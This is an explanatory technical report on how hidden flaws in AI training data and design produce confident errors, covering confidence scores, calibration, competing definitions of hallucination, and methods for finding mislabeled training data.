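# Hidden flaws in AI systems and the confident errors they cause

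## How a hidden flaw becomes a confident error

A hidden flaw is a defect in an AI system's data, design or training that its developers have not recognised and their usual tests do not detect. A system with such a flaw may work well for months and then produce a seriously wrong output that looks just like its correct ones. This happens both in narrow systems, which do one task such as reading X-rays or transcribing speech, and in general ones such as chatbots. People often call the resulting errors "hallucinations", though the word means different things for the two kinds of system. Finding the flaws requires knowing roughly how these systems learn and what their test scores and confidence scores measure.

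### Learning from examples

Most AI systems today are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. The results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To make a network that tells cats from dogs, developers assemble a training set of examples, each paired with the right answer (the label), rather than writing the rules themselves. The network computes an output for an example, a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the network reproduces most of the labels. Any regularity that lowers the loss can end up in the weights, including a shortcut, which is a cue that happens to predict the label in the training data but is not reliably linked to it elsewhere.

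A large enough network can reproduce its training labels almost perfectly and still fail on new cases. Developers therefore hold back some examples as a test set, used only to estimate the error rate on new cases. Many also keep a smaller validation set for adjusting settings during development. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories. They used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

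A held-out test can reveal memorising, but not a defect shared by the training and test data. Developers usually split one collection at random, so most of its defects end up in both sets. Suppose a hospital archive holds 10,000 X-rays, including 200 that show hairline fractures but are mislabelled "normal". A random test set of 1,000 images will contain about 20 of these. A network that has learned to call such fractures normal will score about two percentage points higher than an otherwise identical network that recognises them, because the test counts the wrong label as correct.

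An X-ray reader has a short list of possible outputs, so a tester can at least mark each one right or wrong. General systems, which in this report are mostly large language models, take open-ended requests across many subjects. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such systems by training one large network on massive and varied data, then adapting it to many uses. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which makes it a very capable autocomplete. In post-training, the later stages, developers use example answers, ratings and rewards to shape the model until it behaves like an assistant. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible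 next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. No test set can cover everything people will ask of such a system, so more of its flaws are likely to stay hidden until someone runs into them.

### Three conditions for harm

Most flaws do no damage most of the time. A hidden flaw generally hurts someone only when the test data share the defect, the output shows no sign of doubt, and the user has no independent way to check it.

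The X-ray archive meets the condition about test data through its labels. Training and test images can also share a scanner, a hospital or a decade, and then the test doesn't measure how the model performs on images from elsewhere or from other periods. Such a change between training and use is usually called distribution shift. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, treat it as normal, with examples such as images from different machines and speech in different accents. Yang and colleagues include it in their definition of reliability, which requires a model to work accurately and consistently under shift as well. The obvious remedy is a test set from another source, labeled by other people, though this takes more work than a random split.

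In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered with a term from statistics, another with an investment fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and the third with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no model replied that it did not know or asked for context. A reader could not tell from the wording that the fund was invented, because a real one would be described just as fluently. The equivalent in a narrow system is a wrong diagnosis displayed with a confidence score of 98%.

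Users can often catch the error if they take the time to check, as when a doctor orders another scan or a lawyer opens the cited judgment. But people rely on these systems most where checking is hard, such as in a clinic with no radiologist. A second AI system is a weaker check than it seems if its developers trained it on the same archive as the first.

Removing any one of these conditions usually stops an error before it does harm. The missing sign of doubt seems the easiest to fix, since many systems already compute a confidence score and could send low-scoring cases to a human. Whether this works depends on how the system produces the score.

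### What a confidence score measures

A classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of several classes, first computes a raw score for every class. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For class $k$ with raw score $z_k$, the result is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the largest of these numbers is the confidence. Take a cat-or-dog classifier that gives some picture a score of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, the confidence in "cat" is 7.39/8.39, or 88%. Now multiply both scores by five. With scores of 10 and 0 the confidence is 99.995%. The ranking of the classes has not changed and no new evidence has come in; the raw scores are simply larger.

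The formula depends only on the gaps between scores, so scores of 102 and 100 also give 88%. The probabilities of the listed classes always add up to 100%, which leaves none for "neither".

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must divide its confidence between those two labels even when it is shown an airplane, an example used by Li and colleagues. Training rewards the network for finding features that separate cats from dogs, so if the airplane happens to have some of the features that count towards "cat", the score for "cat" will be high. A low softmax confidence means that the known labels are hard to tell apart for this input. It doesn't measure whether the input belongs with the training data at all, which the network had no reason to learn.

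One could instead measure how far an input's features inside the network lie from those of the training images. Li and colleagues tested this by showing pictures of dogs to a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. Given one picture of a dog and one of a familiar kind, the distance measure ranked the dog as more foreign about 54% of the time (a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The dogs' features overlapped with the cats' because nothing in training had separated them.

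In practice, too, a network's confidence can be high on inputs unlike its training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. They recorded its average confidence on pictures from outside that collection. They then trained a second version that also received noise images, altered to produce the highest possible confidence, and penalized it for high confidence on them.

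| Pictures given to the network | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Street-view house numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, but the ordinary network averaged 82.5% on noise. It was less confident on unfamiliar pictures than on its own test photographs, but the difference was too small for a usable filter. A cut-off that keeps 95% of the genuine CIFAR-10 photographs also lets through 78% of the house numbers. The extra training fixed this for noise and mostly fixed it for house numbers, without reducing accuracy. It changed nothing for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training photographs but show different things. This is a problem for anyone checking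 a real system, because a scan from an unfamiliar machine resembles a familiar scan far more than it resembles noise.

### The theorem of 2018 and what followed

Hein and colleagues are better known for a proof about the extreme case, in networks built on the ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Suppose all the numbers in an input are multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, as in the cat example, but $\alpha$ keeps growing instead of stopping at five. Because there are finitely many regions and they are convex, the input eventually enters an outer region that it never leaves. From there, each class score follows a straight line in $\alpha$. The lines have different slopes,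 so the gap between the top score and the rest grows without limit and softmax confidence approaches 100%.

The result holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights that a normally trained network should meet. It does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, but the effect still appears within the permitted range. The researchers scaled up random noise until the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of about 8, and then forced the pixel values back into range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. Training with noise cut that share to 3.4%.

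Later work has reduced the problem but not quite removed it. The Bayesian approach replaces the single set of weights with a spread of plausible ones and averages over them. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that even a version that takes little computation, applied only to the last layer, keeps confidence from rising all the way to 100%. This fix is partial. Far from the data, the average score and its spread both grow in proportion to distance, so confidence settles at a constant below 100%, which can still be high. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same researchers added a term whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. Uncertainty then grows faster than the score, and confidence falls to an even split between the classes.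 Training several ordinary ReLU networks and comparing their answers does not solve the problem. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends the convergence result to uncertainty measures based on such groups.

Newer designs also differ from the networks in the theorem, and many include layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a layer to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such step anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded however far the input lies from the training data. The proof covers idealised, infinitely wide networks that predict a quantity, and experiments with ordinary networks agreed with it. However, a network with bounded scores can still be very confident. If the gap between two class scores can never exceed 10, confidence can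 still reach 99.995%. Replacing the ReLU with a smoother operation does not obviously help either. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that the theory does not carry over automatically. They report that the error of a network built on the GELU, a popular smooth alternative, grew without limit on both sides of the training data, although the shape of a single GELU unit suggests that it should level off on one side.

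The theorem is mainly of historical interest because it covers only ReLU networks and extreme inputs, which are rare. The objection from Li and colleagues does not depend on ReLU or on extreme inputs, and they find that it still holds for larger models, groups of models, and models trained on selected examples of unfamiliar inputs.

### Calibration

On familiar inputs confidence scores can be quite informative, and there is a standard way to find out how informative. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right: of all the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To measure the mismatch, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The gap in that bin is 20 percentage points. Expected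 calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th of $M$ bins and $n$ is the total number of answers. If the 100 answers belong to a test of 1,000, and the other 900 show no gap, the ECE is only 2 points, even though the system is badly overconfident in the bin where a user would be inclined to trust it. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which would be 20 points here.

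Guo and colleagues found that the accurate networks of 2017 were poorly calibrated. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, against 4.85% for a much older and less accurate design. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the scores larger, which keeps raising confidence. They recommend temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one number chosen on the validation set. This does not change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same, and it reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.26%. But the method assumes that later inputs resemble the validation set. Hein and colleagues noted that it fails far from the training data, where the gap between scores grows without limit and dividing by a fixed number cannot keep confidence down.

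The overconfidence found in 2017 no longer describes all image classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer ones are right more often than their confidence suggests on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6%. On heavily corrupted images, the same correction could make calibration worse. At the highest level of corruption, it raised the ECE of another model, EVA, by 3.4 points. The pattern from web photographs also carried over poorly to four sets of medical images, where the type of network mattered more than its generation. A calibration figure from a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a model will be on images from a hospital's own scanner. In language models, pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, and later training can disturb them.

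Even at the right hospital, a good calibration score doesn't show which answers are wrong, because calibration is a property of groups of answers. A system that reports 70% confidence on every case and is right on 70% of them has an ECE of zero, even though it is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The score also depends on the labels. In the archive with the misfiled fractures, each confident "normal" on a fractured bone counts as correct, so the flaw improves both the calibration score and the measured accuracy.

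### The order of the checks

A sound check therefore starts by defining what counts as an error and what reference to judge it against. It then examines the training data, the cues the system has learned, how the system is built, and the incentives in its training. Measured error rates mean little until these steps are done. The next steps are to apply methods for catching errors in use and to trace each error that gets through back to its cause.

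## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

A tester has to define hallucination before counting hallucinations, because researchers use the word for several faults and for two techniques that are not faults. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) ask what a developer has measured when they report that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40%. The answer depends largely on the developer's field.

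### From face pictures to software agents

In computer vision, "hallucination" first referred to something useful. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a "face hallucination" algorithm in 1999 that turned a small, coarse picture of a face into a larger, sharper one by adding plausible detail. The detail is a guess based on other faces, so it suits a family photograph better than a police investigation. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) recounts that the term also came to cover a fault in image generators, which sometimes produced distorted objects or objects with no counterpart in the real world.

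Protein designers still use the word "hallucination" for a deliberate method. Their software starts from a random chain of amino acids and keeps changing it until a network that predicts protein shapes gives a sharp prediction. Researchers then make the protein and check whether it folds that way. The Nobel committee that honoured one of these designers, David Baker, avoided the word and wrote of "imaginative protein creation".

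In machine translation, "hallucination" became a criticism. Katherine Lee and her co-authors (2019) used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Small changes to the input could trigger them. Researchers working on summaries then extended the word to anything in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news article in which a company called TechCorp misses analysts' expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. A summary saying that TechCorp "exceeded" expectations contains an intrinsic hallucination. Adding the year the company was founded would be an extrinsic one, even if the year was right.

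Chatbots often have no source document, so people began to check their answers against facts about the world. When Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 2 in 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". Surveys now often separate factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input. In practice the categories overlap. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source document, but their example is a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, which contradicts a known fact with no source document involved. Their example of a faithfulness error is an answer that dates the *Mona Lisa* to the 17th century, based on a passage that names Leonardo da Vinci as the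 painter but gives no date. A checker could only reject that answer by knowing when Leonardo lived, which is a fact about the world.

In medical imaging, a hallucination is a structure that appears in a processed scan but not in the patient's body. The newest use of the word concerns agents, which are language models that operate other software, such as a web browser. Liu and colleagues describe an agent instructed to press "Submit" on a payment form. The agent writes that it is clicking the Submit button, but the page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". When a classifier picks the wrong label from a fixed list, researchers usually call the error a misclassification rather than a hallucination.

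### The reference world

In a paper that they posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, Liu and colleagues argue that all the faults above have the same structure. Some claim in the output is false according to whatever the task treats as true. To make this exact, they ask the tester to specify four things:

- The reference world, $W = (S, H, R)$, is what the task treats as true. $S$ is the set of possible states, such as board positions or the facts in a document. $H$ is the set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier actions, and $R$ contains the rules on which states and histories can go together.
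- The view, $V(W, x)$, is the part of that world available to the model for an input $x$.
- The conflict policy, $P$, settles which source wins when two disagree.
- The truth function, $T_{W,P}(x, c)$, labels each claim $c$ as true, false or unknown.

If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in an output $y$, then $y$ contains a hallucination exactly when

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \;:\; T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

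An answer is a hallucination if it contains even one false claim. Suppose a model answers from memory that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for his novels of alienation. The view is empty because the model was given no document, but the reference world still contains the fact that Jon Fosse won. The answer is therefore a hallucination, even though Murakami does write such novels.

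The conflict policy matters most in the example that opens Liu and colleagues' paper. A model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's home as 221B Baker Street, London, and is asked where he lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, whereas one who works on general questions might accept it because it is true. If the reference world contains both the passage and the ordinary facts of the world, whether the answer counts as a hallucination depends on which of them has priority.

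| Claim | The passage is the only authority | Facts of the world override the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | unknown | true |
| Holmes has no real address | false | true |
| Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street | true | false |

The model's answer consists of the claims in the top two rows, so it is a hallucination under the passage-only policy and correct under the other policy. The plain answer "221B Baker Street" gets the opposite verdicts. Someone testing a reading-comprehension tool and someone testing a fact-checker could therefore correctly rank these two answers in opposite orders. The label in the middle row also depends on what "no real address" means. If it means only that Holmes has no address outside fiction, the passage does not contradict it, and the label changes from false to unknown.

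The framework works best where a program can compute the truth. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark from members of the same team, applies it to grid-based worlds, chess and command-line tasks. In chess, the state is the position and the history is the list of moves. The model receives the position and whose turn it is, and a chess engine checks whether its claims about legal moves or captures are true, so no human has to label anything. The command-line tasks are closer to real use, but their long, messy records make it harder to isolate a particular kind of failure.

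No complete reference world exists for open questions. Liu and colleagues concede this and recommend a limited, dated source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The test then measures agreement with that source, including any mistakes in it.

The label "unknown" causes a less obvious problem. The formula counts only false claims, so it misses extrinsic hallucinations, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. This would be a poor result for a tool that summarises medical records, where an invented allergy does harm because nothing in the record refutes it. To include such claims, a tester has to add an explicit rule that anything absent from the source counts as false.

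Liu and colleagues also want to reserve "hallucination" for errors in the model's picture of the world. An agent that sees the payment form correctly and presses "Cancel" anyway has made a planning error. They also exclude cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned from training to sound sure regardless. The first distinction is practical because the agent's stated reasoning usually shows which buttons it took to be on the page. The second is much harder to apply because a confident falsehood looks the same whichever way it arose. The formula refers only to claims in the output, so it would count the falsehood as a hallucination in both cases.

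### Confident errors only

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues propose a narrower definition, in which a hallucination is a wrong answer that the model gives without explicitly expressing uncertainty. A model that replies "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912" may be unhelpful or wrong, but it has warned the reader. They chose confidence as the criterion because nearly everything a current language model writes is fluent, so a definition based on plausibility would exclude almost nothing.

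They then sort hallucinations into two types by rewording the question. If some equivalent wording produces the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from a puzzle in psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If no wording produces the right answer, the error is a confabulation, which probably means that the model lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. The distinction is useful because a better prompt may fix a semantic illusion, while a confabulation is likely to need outside information or more training.

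The labelling rule applies to a particular model and a question $Q$ with a known answer. Let $c_0$ be the original prompt and $\mathcal{V}(Q)$ a set of other test conditions: rewordings that add no hints, different instructions, and different settings for how the software picks tokens. If the response $r(c_0)$ is correct, there is no error to label. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

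- semantic illusion, if at least one condition produces a correct answer;
- expressed uncertainty, if none does but the model admits doubt under at least one condition, the original included;
- confabulation, if the model is wrong and shows no doubt under every condition.

In symbols, the rule for a confabulation is

$$\forall c \in \{c_0\} \cup \mathcal{V}(Q) \;:\; \neg\,\mathrm{correct}(r(c)) \,\wedge\, \neg\,\mathrm{uncertain}(r(c))$$

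Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. If one of ten rewordings, such as "Name Australia's capital city", produces "Canberra", the error is a semantic illusion. Trying more wordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because one correct answer is enough to make the error a semantic illusion. The measured share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the share of questions the model cannot answer correctly under any wording.

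To find out how many rewordings are enough, Kim and colleagues asked two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, trivia and other factual questions, with 30 rewordings of each. About ten rewordings gave nearly the same labels as all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They recommend ten as the default, with the randomness in the model's choice of tokens turned off or kept low. Testers should also plot how the labels change as they add rewordings, since another model or subject may need more.

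The labels are much less stable when the instructions change. With three instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were labeled confabulation and 2% expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues then added a fourth that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, even though the models and their answers to the original prompts were the same.

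The definition applies to a single response, but the rule labels a question based on responses across all conditions. A confident falsehood in response to the original prompt is a hallucination by the definition. If the model would have expressed uncertainty under some other instruction, however, the rule labels the question as expressed uncertainty, which does not count as a hallucination. The reverse also happens. If a model answers the original prompt with "I don't know" and a reworded one correctly, the rule labels the question a "semantic illusion", although the model never stated anything false.

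Guessing can also make an error look like a semantic illusion, because one correct answer is enough to classify it as one. A model that guesses independently on each of ten rewordings of a yes-or-no question will be right at least once 99.9% of the time ($1 - 0.5^{10}$), even if it doesn't know the answer. Lucky guesses are less likely on questions whose answer is a name or a date, like most of those in the experiment. But even there, Gemma answered the median semantic illusion correctly on only 17% of rewordings, and Llama on only 13%. For questions with few possible answers, a tester should require more than one correct response.

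The simplest approach is to label the answer the user received, combining the reference from Liu and colleagues with the confidence requirement from Kim and colleagues. From here on, a hallucination is content that is presented without any sign of doubt but is false or unsupported when judged against the task's reference. A confabulation is a confident wrong answer that no rewording corrects, and a semantic illusion is one that some equivalent wording corrects. Declining to answer is an abstention, not a hallucination.

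Much of the published evidence uses other definitions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident error. Another 40% counted any factual error, however hesitant, 21% counted output unfaithful to a given text, and 4% counted output that contradicts itself. Of the 24 first authors of such papers whom the team surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. The survey is small and covers people who publish on the subject rather than those who build products. Still, a figure taken from this literature probably mixes confident errors with admissions of doubt unless the paper states otherwise. This also affects claims about detection, because many detectors flag admitted doubt more readily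 than confident error.

### The argument over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus. Critics object that a language model perceives nothing, and that the metaphor makes ordinary software errors sound like the quirks of a mind. They have proposed several replacement terms.

"Confabulation," the clinical term for false stories that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive, seems closer to what a chatbot does when it invents a reference. Kim and colleagues reply that the term implies missing or inaccessible knowledge, so it fits only one type of error and excludes cases where the model can answer correctly if the question is worded differently. Other researchers already use the word in another sense. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, associate it with semantic entropy, a method that looks for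 answers whose meaning changes when the same question is repeated. By that usage, an answer that varies between attempts and is sometimes right could be a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion.

"Fabrication" has more support among researchers. Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues surveyed 171 practitioners in 2024, and about 40% preferred it. The word doesn't imply anything about perception or memory, and it suits an invented court case well. It fits the TechCorp summary less well, because the model reversed the meaning of a sentence it was given but didn't invent any company or figure. Alansari and Luqman accordingly use "factual fabrication" only for claims that nobody can verify, and keep a separate category for contradictions of known facts.

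Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) argue for the term "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They say a language model is indifferent to truth even when it happens to be right. That may be a fair description of the system as a whole, but a tester can't use it to count errors, because it applies to correct answers as much as to wrong ones. Müller and colleagues take the criticism seriously and reply that users meet confident falsehoods whatever they are called, and must decide what to do about them. They also cite evidence that larger models can assess their own answers reasonably well, which makes it harder to argue that the models are completely indifferent to truth.

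Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to replace such an established word. A replacement would also do little for testing, since testers would still need a reference and a conflict policy to identify a "fabrication".

### Whether the reader notices

Müller and colleagues raise a different objection, which changing the term would not resolve. The usual categories describe how a text relates to a reference but leave out the reader. A cautious, unsupported remark that a user notices and ignores can get the same label as a confident one that the user acts on, though only the second does harm.

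Their alternative is a ten-item questionnaire on how reliable a system seemed, scored from −1 to +1. In a trial, 193 people completed it a total of 386 times after conversations designed to provoke errors. They rated honest presentation lowest, at an average of 0.09, compared with 0.18 for the ease of verifying sources and 0.34 for factual accuracy. But nobody checked whether the answers were true, and Müller and colleagues say that the scale measures perceived reliability, so a persuasive false answer could score very well.

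Kim and colleagues require a hallucination to be expressed with confidence, which partly meets the objection because readers can use an expression of doubt as a cue. Defining a hallucination by whether someone was misled would go too far, since the same output would then count when a student read it but not when a specialist did. It is better to label the text itself and record separately how easily the intended users could have caught the error.

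### One set of outputs, three counts

The choice of definition can double the number of hallucinations counted. Suppose a museum's chatbot is instructed to answer from a leaflet. According to the leaflet, Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa* on canvas, and it hangs in the Louvre. The painting is actually on a poplar panel. The columns use the three most common definitions in the audit, and "yes" means the output counts as a hallucination.

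| Output | Confident factual error | Any factual error | Unfaithful to the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leonardo painted it." | no | no | no |
| "Michelangelo painted it." | yes | yes | yes |
| "It is on canvas." | yes | yes | no |
| "It is on a poplar panel." | no | no | yes |
| "A thief stole it in 1911." | no | no | yes |
| "I'm not sure, but perhaps it dates from the 17th century." | no | yes | yes |
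| Total | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The hallucination rate is 33%, 50% or 67%, depending on the definition, and only the answer about Michelangelo counts as a hallucination in all three columns. If a developer corrected the chatbot's information about the canvas but did not correct the leaflet, the score would improve in the first two columns and worsen in the third. The theft happened, but the leaflet does not mention it, so the chatbot's statement about it is an extrinsic hallucination for anyone who treats the leaflet as the reference.

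Broader definitions raise the count further. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes 11 types of hallucination, including leaving out required information, repeating oneself and giving an answer of the wrong length. Under this scheme, a true two-paragraph answer is a hallucination if the visitor asked for one sentence.

### What to write down before testing

A tester who settles the definition after seeing the outputs can choose the one that gives the most convenient total. The choices therefore belong in writing before the first run. For a tool that summarises hospital records, the tester would need to settle the following:

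- What is the reference, and of what date? Here it might be the patient's record as it stood when the tool ran.
- How much of the reference could the tool see? A summary may be wrong only because the software passed on half of the record.
- Which source wins in a conflict? A corrected laboratory result might override an earlier note, and the record might override general medical knowledge.
- What is a single claim? "She takes aspirin daily for her heart" contains a drug, a frequency and a reason, and the tool can get each of them wrong.
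- Do unsupported claims count? In a medical summary they should.
- What wording counts as doubt? If the record has "possible pneumonia" and the summary has "pneumonia", the tool has removed a warning. The tester must also decide how to treat abstentions.
- Which faults go into a separate tally? Omissions can be just as dangerous as inventions here, but a single total would hide which of the two the tool produces.
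- If the tester will divide errors into confabulations and semantic illusions, how many rewordings, which instructions and which settings will the test use? For a summary, this means rewording the request and leaving the record unchanged.

The plan should also name who labels the outputs and how they settle disagreements, because applying written definitions still takes judgement. When Xu and colleagues built their test set, two of the team independently judged whether each example fitted its intended type and met the other written criteria. They agreed about 81% of the time, even though the team had drawn up the 11 types itself.

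## Checking the training data for errors, leaks and planted text

People who label training data apply definitions that leave room for judgement, and many datasets have no written definitions. A network trained on those labels also learns the labelers' mistakes. A tester therefore checks the labels first, then looks for overlap between training and test data, and then for planted text.

### Wrong labels

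Reading every label is slow, so testers often use a model to choose which ones to read. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out and released as a free software package called cleanlab. It has four steps:

1. Split the data into parts (four in the original experiments). Train a model on all but one part, use it to predict the labels of the part left out, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
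2. For each class, take the items that carry its label and average the probability the model gave to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each item to the class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several, choose the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave the item out.
4. Count the items in a table of given labels against likely labels, and flag those where the two differ.

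The threshold for class $j$ is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}_j(x)$$

where $X_j$ is the set of items labeled $j$ and $\hat{p}_j(x)$ is the predicted probability that item $x$ belongs to $j$.

Suppose five X-rays are labeled "fracture" and five are labeled "normal". For the first five, the model's probabilities of a fracture are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.70. For the other five, its probabilities of "normal" are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.64.

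| Given label | Likely "fracture" | Likely "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| "fracture" | 4 | 1 |
| "normal" | 1 | 3 |

One X-ray labelled "fracture" has a 0.9 probability of being normal, and one labelled "normal" has a 0.8 probability of being a fracture. Both pass the threshold for the other class, so a radiologist should look at them. The X-ray with 0.4 for "normal" and 0.6 for "fracture" reaches neither threshold, although simply comparing labels with the model's top answers would have flagged it. To estimate the error rate, the method scales each row to total its original five labels. The second row becomes 1.25 and 3.75, so the estimate is 2.25 wrong labels in ten, or 22.5%.

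Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Leopards may be mislabeled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every leopard must have the same chance of each mistake. Human labelers often break this condition because they make most of their mistakes on particular kinds of item, such as hairline fractures.

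Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. They showed flagged items to five crowd workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. An average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the sketches of QuickDraw. These are lower limits because nobody checked the unflagged items.

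The rate for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 5.8% of 50,000 validation images. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the same images from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. In ReaL, another human relabeling, the figure was 15.7%. The two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so even careful human review doesn't settle every case. Volkov and colleagues had to keep revising their guidelines. They changed one snake from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

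Larson and Leach (2026) test confident learning more directly in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers spent about two years inspecting every page, and the project lead reviewed their doubtful cases. They found errors in 10.5% of the labels, counting pages that fit several categories or none as errors. Larson and Leach also ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using the predictions of eleven models. The human review had found 11.8% of these labels wrong or uncertain, but confident learning estimated between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on the model. It found at most 23% of the wrong labels, and it found the fewest, about one in ten, when it used the most accurate model's predictions.

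The method did badly because the mistakes followed a pattern. Nearly a third of the "letters" had faulty labels, and 84% of those that the team could relabel were memos. A model trained on these pages learns that many memos count as letters and gives the wrong label a high probability, so confident learning doesn't flag it. It would miss the hairline fractures in the X-ray archive for the same reason. RVL-CDIP also contains hundreds of placeholder pages that read "image not available", most of them labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that the team trained on the original labels called each of the 54 placeholders in the test set an advertisement, which counted as correct for 43 of them.

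The best published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, which means the model disagrees with about 480 test labels. More than 4,300 test labels are wrong, so the model must be reproducing most of the errors.

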